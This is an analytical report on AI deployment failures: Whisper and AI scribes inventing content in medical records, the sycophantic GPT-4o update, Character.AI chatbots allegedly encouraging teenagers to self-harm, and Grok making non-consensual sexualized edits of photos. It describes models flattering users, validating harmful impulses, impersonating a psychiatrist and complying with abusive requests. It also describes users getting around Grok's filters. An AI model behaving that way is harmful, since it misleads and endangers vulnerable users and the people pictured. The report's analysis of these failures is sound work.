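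Counting only the 12 segments that still failed in December 2023 gives a much lower estimate, 0.09% of the original 13,140. The last row below assumes that doctors catch nine out of ten harmful fabrications before signing the note.

| For 10,000 consultations | Spring 2023 rate (1.4%) | Errors that persisted in December 2023 (0.09%) |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with invented text | 8,400 | 550 |
| Segments with harmful inventions | 3,200 | 210 |
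| Consultations with at least one invention | 5,700 | 530 |
| Harmful inventions left after review | 320 | 21 |

The calculation assumes that consultations resemble the research interviews and that every segment is equally and independently likely to contain an invention. In practice, inventions probably cluster in recordings with long pauses, so fewer consultations would be affected but some would contain several. The lower estimate leaves out new inventions, like the one in the December sample. Nabla's version may also have behaved differently from the standard model. But 7 million visits is 700 times the number in the example, so even a rate well below the lower estimate would leave many false statements in medical records.

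The same rates might be acceptable for a podcast transcript. Someone who reads an odd sentence about a knife will probably ignore it, but a plausible false statement about a drug may stay in a patient's record for years. To judge whether Whisper is fit for medical notes, a hospital would need to know how often serious errors occur, which patients they affect, and how many remain after the doctor's review, none of which word error rate measures.

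### Medical scribes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have reduced how often Whisper invents text but have not eliminated the problem. Most of this work uses recordings with no speech, where the correct transcript is blank and Whisper fails much more often than it does in conversation. Barański and colleagues found that one version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The method in *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut invented text on recordings without speech by more than 80%, without making the model transcribe speech less accurately. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the model's internal signals while it ran, which lowered the rate for large-v3 from 87%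 to 27% on their recordings.

These repairs help patients only if the companies that sell medical tools adopt them. Whisper is still widely used, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that Whisper's faults can spread because developers train other models on its transcripts.

AI scribes, which transcribe a visit and draft the doctor's note, have a second source of error. A language model summarizes the transcript, and it can invent or omit things even if the transcript is perfect. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences contained inventions, and that 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, if errors are independent, a note of 20 sentences has about a one in four chance of containing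 at least one invention.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI scribe in real use at the University of California, Davis. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found invented information in 11.5% of the rated drafts and accidental omissions in 18%. Most errors were fairly minor, but 5.3% of the rated drafts had at least one that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start taking aspirin.

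The protection therefore depends on doctors reading the drafts carefully. Doctors left 14.9% of a larger set of 960 notes unchanged, which doesn't prove neglect, since two-thirds of the rated drafts had no problems to fix. The physicians were volunteers judging notes from their own visits, so the study may not reflect how a tired or less interested doctor would use the tool. Some errors are also hard to spot. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews describes a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein, from which an AI scribe inferred that she was a vegetarian. The article also reports that 11 AI scribes wrote worse notes than human clinicians in a comparison, and were less consistent when there was background noise, a face mask or a non-native speaker.

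Ontario's government had approved 20 AI scribe vendors that healthcare providers could buy from. In May 2026, the province's auditor general criticized that approval in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 products had at least one problem in tests on two simulated consultations. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that 45% of the products invented content and more than half included incorrect medical information, such as the wrong drug.

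A provincial minister replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in actual visits, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. This defense is weak because about 5,000 Ontario doctors were using scribes and the province had approved the products despite the results. Critics made a better point, that newer products have improved. Two conversations are also too few to estimate how often any one product fails.

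### Conditions attached to the task

AI companies now write conditions for risky tasks into their terms. Unlike Microsoft's registration of face recognition customers, these conditions usually don't require customers to get their purpose approved beforehand.

Anthropic's rules on human review and disclosure cover recommendations about individuals in 11 high-risk areas, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and public benefits. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, any license the law requires for the work, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The disclosure doesn't have to name the model.

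In medicine, the requirements cover diagnosis, changes to treatment, and the interpretation of an individual's symptoms or test results. The policy exempts general information, and internal drafting and summarization that isn't the final recommendation. A scribe that only drafts a record for the doctor may fall outside the requirements, although a false diagnosis in that record could influence the next doctor's decision. The requirements would apply if the scribe suggested a diagnosis or a dose. Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions entirely in the individual's favor, such as paying an insurance claim, where a mistake is less likely to hurt that person.

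The scope of these rules has changed. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* introduced them and mentioned products that affect healthcare decisions and legal guidance. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited them to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy drops that distinction and applies the rules to anyone who uses the models to make a high-risk recommendation.

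OpenAI's conditions for Whisper depended on how a customer obtained it. Fox's *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, published after the Associated Press investigation, reported that OpenAI said its usage policies prohibited API customers from using Whisper in certain high-stakes decisions. OpenAI gave people who downloaded the model only the recommendation in the model card.

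The European Union's AI Act puts similar conditions into law. It sorts many AI systems by their intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The same model can therefore be part of a high-risk system in one product but not in another. Euronews (2025) gives analyzing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk purposes. A medical scribe is harder to classify, and its risk category depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device.

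The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them so that companies would first have the necessary technical standards and guidelines. The amendment that postponed them, called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those embedded in products.

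### Who can check

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see the requests and answers. Anthropic monitors them to enforce its policy, and can warn, limit or suspend a customer. But its records don't show whether a doctor read a draft before signing it or whether anyone told the patient about the AI. A scribe vendor can see how much doctors edit, as the one at Davis did, but has little commercial reason to publish bad results. The hospital can best check the notes, if it keeps recordings long enough to compare a sample with them.

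Buyers and regulators have often not done this work. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that 11 of Ontario's 20 approved vendors had not submitted the outside security reports or certification that the province required, and five had not submitted the required risk or privacy assessments. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that a patient watchdog in England found 27 scribes in use, none regulated as a medical device. US regulators do not classify scribes as medical devices either, according to Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*.

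The developer loses even this partial view when people download the model, as they did with GPT-2. People downloaded one version of Whisper more than 4.2 million times in one month in 2024. OpenAI cannot cut off a hospital that ignores its advice or make a vendor install a better version. Microsoft repeats the warning about high-risk uses in its catalogue entry, *openai-whisper-large*, but a patient whose doctor uses a finished product is unlikely to see it.

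The EU's approach can cover some of these cases, because a company that sells a system for a high-risk purpose has obligations whether it rents the model or downloads it. Regulators can inspect that company's documents and testing without OpenAI's help, but a clinic that sets up its own copy of Whisper is harder for them to find.

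## Consumer chatbots: the GPT-4o update and Character.AI's teenage users

Hospitals that adopted Whisper had doctors who could correct its mistakes, but someone who talks to a chatbot at home usually has nobody to do so. Companies offer these products to almost anyone who signs up, so the users include children and people in a mental health crisis. In April 2025 OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users an update that flattered them and encouraged some of their worst ideas, then withdrew it within days. Character.AI let teenagers hold open-ended conversations with artificial companions for about three years and stopped only after several families sued.

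### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used the product each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI regularly adjusted the model's personality and helpfulness. It began releasing one such update on April 24 and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

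The updated model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through overly flattering or agreeable answers. More seriously, the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

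By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update. Late that night, it tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The sycophancy came from how OpenAI trained the update. After a model has learned from examples of good answers, OpenAI trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each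 change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some made-up scores show how harmless changes can add up to a bad one. Say the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while user feedback gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the weight on user feedback and 1 − w the weight on the main signal, the total scores are:

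honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If w starts at 0.30 and three changes each add 0.05, the honest answer still scores higher after any one of them, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong. All three together raise w to 0.45, and training begins to reward flattery.

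### How approval stood in for safety

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its automated tests covered mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though some checked how the model answered people asking about suicide or health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The automated tests of behavior generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model.

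Before launch, some of the experts OpenAI had asked to spend time talking with the updated model reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but no test required for launch measured either one. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call."

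User approval had entered the process three times by then. Thumbs-up ratings helped train the model, ratings and preferences measured its success in the trial, and the trial's result decided the launch. The trial was hardly an independent check, because A/B tests are good at catching faults that annoy people, and this fault was pleasant and had just been strengthened by training.

User approval is worth measuring because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But approval is misleading when an answer pleases someone now and harms them later, and OpenAI conceded that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Word error rate had misled Whisper's buyers in much the same way.

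OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- **Blocking launches:** Problems of behavior, such as deception, unreliability or personality, can now stop a release even when the A/B results are good.
- **Testing:** OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, and gave more weight to the opinions of people who try the model by hand.
- **Early users:** Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
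- **Announcements:** OpenAI will describe even small updates and their known limitations.

OpenAI also admitted that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work. Its tests had not kept up with this change in how people used ChatGPT.

Narrower access would have helped only a little. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, and volunteers might have complained sooner. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group, and their approval persuaded it to go ahead. A check at sign-up also seems unlikely to identify the people whom flattery would hurt, since someone who is well at sign-up can be in crisis a month later. The model itself had to change, and OpenAI could change it for everyone within days because it ran the model on its own servers.

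### Character.AI: companions for anyone over 13

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character Technologies in 2021. The company's product, Character.AI, lets people create characters and talk with them. Some imitate celebrities or cartoon figures, and others are presented as therapists or doctors. The service opened in September 2022 and grew to about 20 million monthly users.

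Character.AI's two founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a model designed for open-ended conversation. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Google had decided not to release LaMDA to the public because of unresolved safety concerns, and that the founders knew this. It quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer, one of the founders, said that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything," and that a startup could move faster.

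Character.AI always marketed its service as safe for people aged 13 and over, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, gives the minimum age as 16 and warns that users can easily enter a false date of birth.

In early 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a deep attachment to Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI lacked proper safeguards, that the relationship caused her son to withdraw from his family, and that the service did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. Other families also sued, including two in Texas who accused the company of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17. A chatbot had allegedly encouraged one of the children to hurt himself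 and to consider violence against his parents.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States, but the judge refused. The ruling allowed the case to continue, but did not establish that a chatbot had caused the boy's death. Google said that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had no part in designing or managing its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Chatbot companies could also invoke Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, but courts have rejected this defense for chatbots, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

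No trial tested that question. On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that the terms were not immediately available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

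Kentucky sued the company and its founders the day after the settlement filing, and its claims are also still allegations. In October 2026 the state filed an unredacted version of the suit, describing chats from 2025 in which characters allegedly insulted users and encouraged them to harm themselves. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that it is unclear how the chats came about and that the filing does not give the ages of everyone involved. Pennsylvania brought a different complaint in May 2026, over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake license number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

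### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On October 29, 2025, before the settlements, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit to zero by November 25. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the change would affect about 10% of the company's 20 million users.

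Character.AI's stated reason was that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." Until then the company had mostly treated the problem as one of content, and in 2024 it had introduced a version of its chat for teenagers with extra protections. Filters can remove sexual or violent messages, but they don't stop a lonely 14-year-old from spending every evening talking to a chatbot that is always available.

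The content controls were also imperfect. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a test by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organization. A reporter told a chatbot modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child, and it went on flirting with her. An age check at sign-up cannot fix this problem, because the system did not change its behavior even when it had strong reason to think it was talking to a child.

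At 14, Sewell Setzer was old enough to use Character.AI under the company's own rules, so better age checks alone would not have kept him away from the characters. If the company had limited companion chat to adults from the beginning and enforced the limit, he probably would not have had the conversations that his mother's lawsuit describes. No court has ruled on whether he would have lived.

Restricting access also leaves the product unchanged for everyone else. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but objected that the features that foster emotional dependence remained and affect adults too. Duffy notes that users and mental health experts have warned of chatbots contributing to delusions and isolation among adults. Adults are entitled to take more risks than children, which is a reasonable argument for letting them keep the service. The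 argument is weaker for a character that claims to be a psychiatrist, since the user has not knowingly accepted that risk.

### Three ways to check age

An age limit is an access tier in which the company checks only the user's age. Security professionals who apply to a scheme such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program expect to prove who they are, but the hundreds of millions of people who want help with homework or a recipe do not, so consumer companies look for a less demanding check.

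The cheapest method is declaration, in which users enter their date of birth. It reveals little about the user, but a child can get around it by entering a different year. Kentucky alleges that children could still reach Character.AI's open-ended chats this way after the ban.

The second method is age prediction, in which a classifier estimates age from how someone uses the service. Character.AI built a model that uses which characters a person talks to and other information from the site or from outside companies. It planned to apply the model to new and existing users and automatically move anyone who appeared to be under 18 to the teenage version, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*.

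The third method is checking documents, which Character.AI uses for appeals. An adult misclassified as a minor can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, most adults never have to prove their age.

OpenAI added protections for young people after it too faced lawsuits. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son harmful information. OpenAI responded that it took safety seriously, and introduced parental controls. It also uses age prediction to apply its safeguards for teenagers, according to FeedBagel's *Character.AI Implements Age Restrictions, Banning Users Under 18 from AI Character Chats*. Meta announced controls that let parents block some or all of its AI characters and see summaries of the topics their children discuss.

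Unlike Character.AI's approach, these let teenagers keep using the chatbot, which makes sense for a general-purpose product. Nearly a third of US teenagers use chatbots every day, according to a Pew survey that Duffy cites, and many of them are doing schoolwork. Teenagers would lose much more by being excluded from ChatGPT than from companion chat. But the protected version then has to be safe for them, so OpenAI still depends on the model's behavior after the company has worked out a user's age.

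### What errors in age prediction cost

Character.AI gave no error rates when it announced its age model, and Jain complained that the company had not explained how the checks would work in practice. The rates matter because, unless a company improves its classifier, it can catch more minors only by misclassifying more adults as minors.

This example uses a hypothetical service with 20 million users, of whom 2 million are minors. The percentages below are assumptions. The lenient setting flags a user only when there are strong signs that the user is a minor, and the strict setting flags anyone who might be one.

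| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged | 1,800,000 (90%) | 1,960,000 (98%) |
| Minors missed | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Adults flagged by mistake | 900,000 (5%) | 2,700,000 (15%) |
| Adults as a share of all flagged users | 33% | 58% |

The strict setting catches 160,000 more minors than the lenient one, but it also mistakes 1.8 million more adults for minors, or about 11 for each additional minor caught. These errors are less serious than false positives in a scheme that rejects applicants permanently, because a misjudged adult can show a document to keep the full service. If one in five misjudged adults will not or cannot do so, the strict setting shuts 540,000 adults out of the full service, compared with 180,000 under the lenient one.

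The right setting depends on how much harm a missed minor could suffer. For a chatbot that might use coarse language, the lenient setting is probably enough. For a companion that can deepen a teenager's despair, 200,000 missed minors is a lot, and a company that accepts that number should make sure the adult version also responds sensibly when a user mentions being 13 or talks about suicide.

The figures in the table also hold only if minors don't try to hide their age. Minors who learn which habits reveal their age may change those habits, and some will borrow an adult's account or identity document. A company would have to measure its error rates again after launch, using a group of users whose true age it knows.

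### Privacy and free expression

Jain asked how Character.AI would protect privacy when it checked people's ages. If a company collects identity documents, a leak could connect a user's legal name to conversations they would never have had under that name. Companies can reduce this risk by having an outside firm do the check, as Character.AI did with Persona. In principle, the firm only has to report that the user is an adult, so the chatbot company never needs to see the document, but the user still has to trust the firm.

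Age prediction avoids most document checks, but it requires the company to analyze what people do and perhaps what they write. In a court filing quoted in The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026), state attorneys general describe Character.AI as holding users' declared and inferred ages alongside their chats and their emotional and health-related disclosures. It used this data for age checks, but also to personalize the service, make money and train its models. A stricter rule could limit data collected for age checks to that purpose, but the company would still keep the chats, since users want to return to old conversations.

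The free-expression objection is that teenagers lose a way to write stories, try out ideas and talk about things they may not want to raise with a parent. Adults who do not want to identify themselves may also lose the chance to discuss private subjects anonymously. Character.AI replied that teenagers could still create things with its characters and would lose only the open-ended conversations. That is a fair answer for creative writing, but it is less satisfying for a teenager who had come to rely on the conversations. Jain warned about the psychological effect of suddenly taking them away. The two-hour limit gave users under four weeks to adjust.

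For adults, the objection is strongest when a company demands a document from everyone, and weaker when it asks only users whom a classifier has flagged. Even then, adults who like the same characters as teenagers do will have to show a document more often than other adults.

Laws now require some protections that do not depend on checking documents. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires chatbot operators to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and to have safeguards against sexually explicit material, according to JD Supra's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI*. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) reports that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on January 1, 2027.

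### The age rule in a bankruptcy sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Two days after the filing, a coalition of 40 attorneys general gave the court a list of problems they wanted any sale to address (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

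The states pointed out that Character.AI had adopted its ban on open-ended chat for minors voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarizes the conditions they proposed. A buyer should keep minors out of open-ended chat and should not rely on self-declared birthdates alone. It should also remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and have safeguards for users in a crisis. The first two conditions restrict access, and the others change the system for adults as well. According to Ryan's *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (2026), Character.AI disputed the states' account of its safety practices and pointed to its age checks, filters and mental health resources.

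The company has since chosen a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new firm backed by a venture fund. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The buyer will receive adult users' data so that those users can keep their characters and chat histories.

The company can keep that promise only if it knows its users' ages. By March 2025 it had recorded more than 21.6 million US accounts, and the holders of more than 2.1 million had declared an age under 18. The states believe that the company probably misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data because it did not check ages adequately from 2022 through 2025. If 2% of the other 19.5 million accounts belonged to minors, the buyer could receive the private conversations of 390,000 children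 and teenagers, unless the age model has since identified them.

In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of user data. They argued that Character.AI had assured users it would not sell their information, and that the contract does not require the buyer to honor the current privacy policy or requests to delete data (Infobae, *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra*, 2026). The privacy policy does allow the company to disclose chats and recordings in connection with a sale (CBS News), so the first argument may be harder to win than the second. The company replies that the buyer wants to run the service and is not a data broker. A bankruptcy court in Delaware is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026.

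## Grok's image editing: payment used as the gate

Character.AI mainly checked the user's age. In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI instead checked whether the user paid. Its chatbot, Grok, had been altering photographs of real people on the social network X, which xAI also owned, and many of the results were sexual. Most of the people harmed were the women and children in the pictures, not Grok's users, and a check on the user could not show whether the people pictured had agreed.

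### An edit button on other people's photographs

X added an "Edit image" button shortly before Christmas 2025, first in its app and by December 26 on its website, as Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) reported. Any user could pick a photograph that someone else had posted, type the change they wanted and get a new version within seconds. Users could also mention Grok's account in a public reply, and Grok would post the altered picture there.

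The button was on by default and people could not opt out, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). PiunikaWeb (2025) pointed out that X did not notify people whose pictures had been edited. The filters on requests were also weak. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, concludes that users did not need to get around any protections, because Grok followed simple, direct requests.

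X did know who had posted the original picture. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for images. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person asking had not written the original post. If X had let people edit only pictures they had posted themselves, it would have stopped most strangers without checking anyone's identity. The rule would have been imperfect, since people also post photographs of others.

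Use of the feature jumped on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

### How many images

Three others besides Bouchaud estimated how much of Grok's public output was sexualized. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed one day of output for Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues made an estimate for the *New York Times*, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published another. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures.

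| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85%, or about 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million in 11 days |

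Different definitions explain much of the spread. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the *Times* counted only women and called its estimate conservative. Oh's figures imply a total of about 190,000 images a day, while the data the *Times* used averaged roughly 490,000. Her count may therefore have missed some images or covered a quieter day. The other three analyses used AI models to classify the images. *Times* reporters checked a selection by hand, and Bouchaud checked 100.

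None of these totals is a count of victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of invented people.

CCDH found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children. It scaled this up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made in the period:

101 / 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

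With only 101 cases, sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, even if every classification was right. Bouchaud's figures suggest a lower number. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of that sample, about 400 images, as showing someone aged 18 or younger, and a manual check found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 6,900 such images. But Bouchaud's sample mostly predates the surge and was not described as random. The true number was probably in the thousands at least, though neither study could confirm anyone's age.

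*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes CCDH's 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. CCDH's category was broader because it included swimwear, and the legal definition of child sexual abuse material varies by country. Musk wrote on January 14 that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement and CCDH's count could both be true, because CCDH's definition did not require nudity.

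### From a paywall to limits on editing

At first xAI left the product as it was and put the responsibility on users. Musk wrote on January 3 that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. News reports quoted an apology from Grok. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) explains that the chatbot had written it at a user's request. xAI itself had not acknowledged the problem.

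Late on January 8, X limited image generation and editing through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. A one-month subscription cost €9, according to EUobserver. Non-subscribers could still make images in Grok's separate app and on its website.

X announced two more limits on January 14. Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also block all Grok users on X from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* reports that X kept the paywall and called it "an extra layer of protection."

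The country-based block depended on the law where the user was. It would do little to protect a woman in a country that banned such images if the person altering her photograph was in a country that did not ban them.

X later gave users a setting to block Grok from editing their photos, but it blocked only edits requested by tagging Grok in a reply, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*.

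### What a payment establishes

Subscribers had given X a name and payment details, as Holyrood reported, so the police would have had information with which to start an investigation. A fee also puts off people who are only mildly curious. Conger and colleagues found that the number of images fell significantly after the change.

AI Forensics' figures allow a rough estimate of how much a paywall alone could reduce sexualized images. Verified users, most of whom pay, made 22% of all images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterward. If these users had kept making images at the same rate, and sexualized ones as often as everyone else, Oh's figure of 6,700 sexualized images an hour would have fallen to about 1,500. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan,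 2026).

A card number does not show what the customer plans to do or whether the person in the photograph consents. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing offenders helps only after they have made the images. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users had targeted, said many of the accounts involved were already verified. The British prime minister's office said X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service," and an EU spokesman said the fundamental issue was the same whether or not users paid, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk's Grok under fire over sexualised images despite new limits* (2026).

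Better identity checks would not have fixed this, because hardly anyone has a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph. xAI had no group of customers with a legitimate use to select, as a company does when it restricts a model that can find flaws in software. It could have removed the function for everyone with little loss to legitimate users.

The paywall also made Grok harder for outsiders to check. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that looks for child abuse images, could not search behind it for criminal material and did not know what subscribers were making, according to NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*.

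### Whether the later limits worked

The limits worked fairly well on Grok's public account. AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of the account's images in late December but in fewer than 10% by January 13 and 14. Much of that drop came before X announced the editing limits, so X may have added filters earlier without saying so.

The limits were much less effective outside Grok's public account. On January 15, Gizmodo's reporters could still generate images with a free account through the Grok tab on X. The separate Grok website edited an image of Musk to put him in a bikini, and would also remove the bikini.

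Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a more systematic test by nine Reuters reporters. They gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, explaining that the person had not consented. In mid-January, Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%), including 31 in which the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. At the end of the month, it complied in 29 of 43 (67%), though with so few requests the drop could be due to chance. The reporters gave the same or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused them all.

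NBC News found that by April, sexualized deepfakes on X had decreased significantly and Grok declined or ignored many public requests. NBC still found dozens of sexual images and videos of real women from the previous month, because users had worked out ways around the filters. None of the women were naked, and none appeared to be minors. X removed most of the posts after NBC asked about them. In June, WIRED found sexualized videos of famous women on Grok's own website, and these also disappeared after WIRED's inquiry, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

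### Investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest and had blocked Grok by January 12. Both soon restored access, and Malaysia's regulator said in April that it was not investigating.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on January 12. One question is whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to the service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would determine whether X had complied, but it had not issued even a provisional decision.

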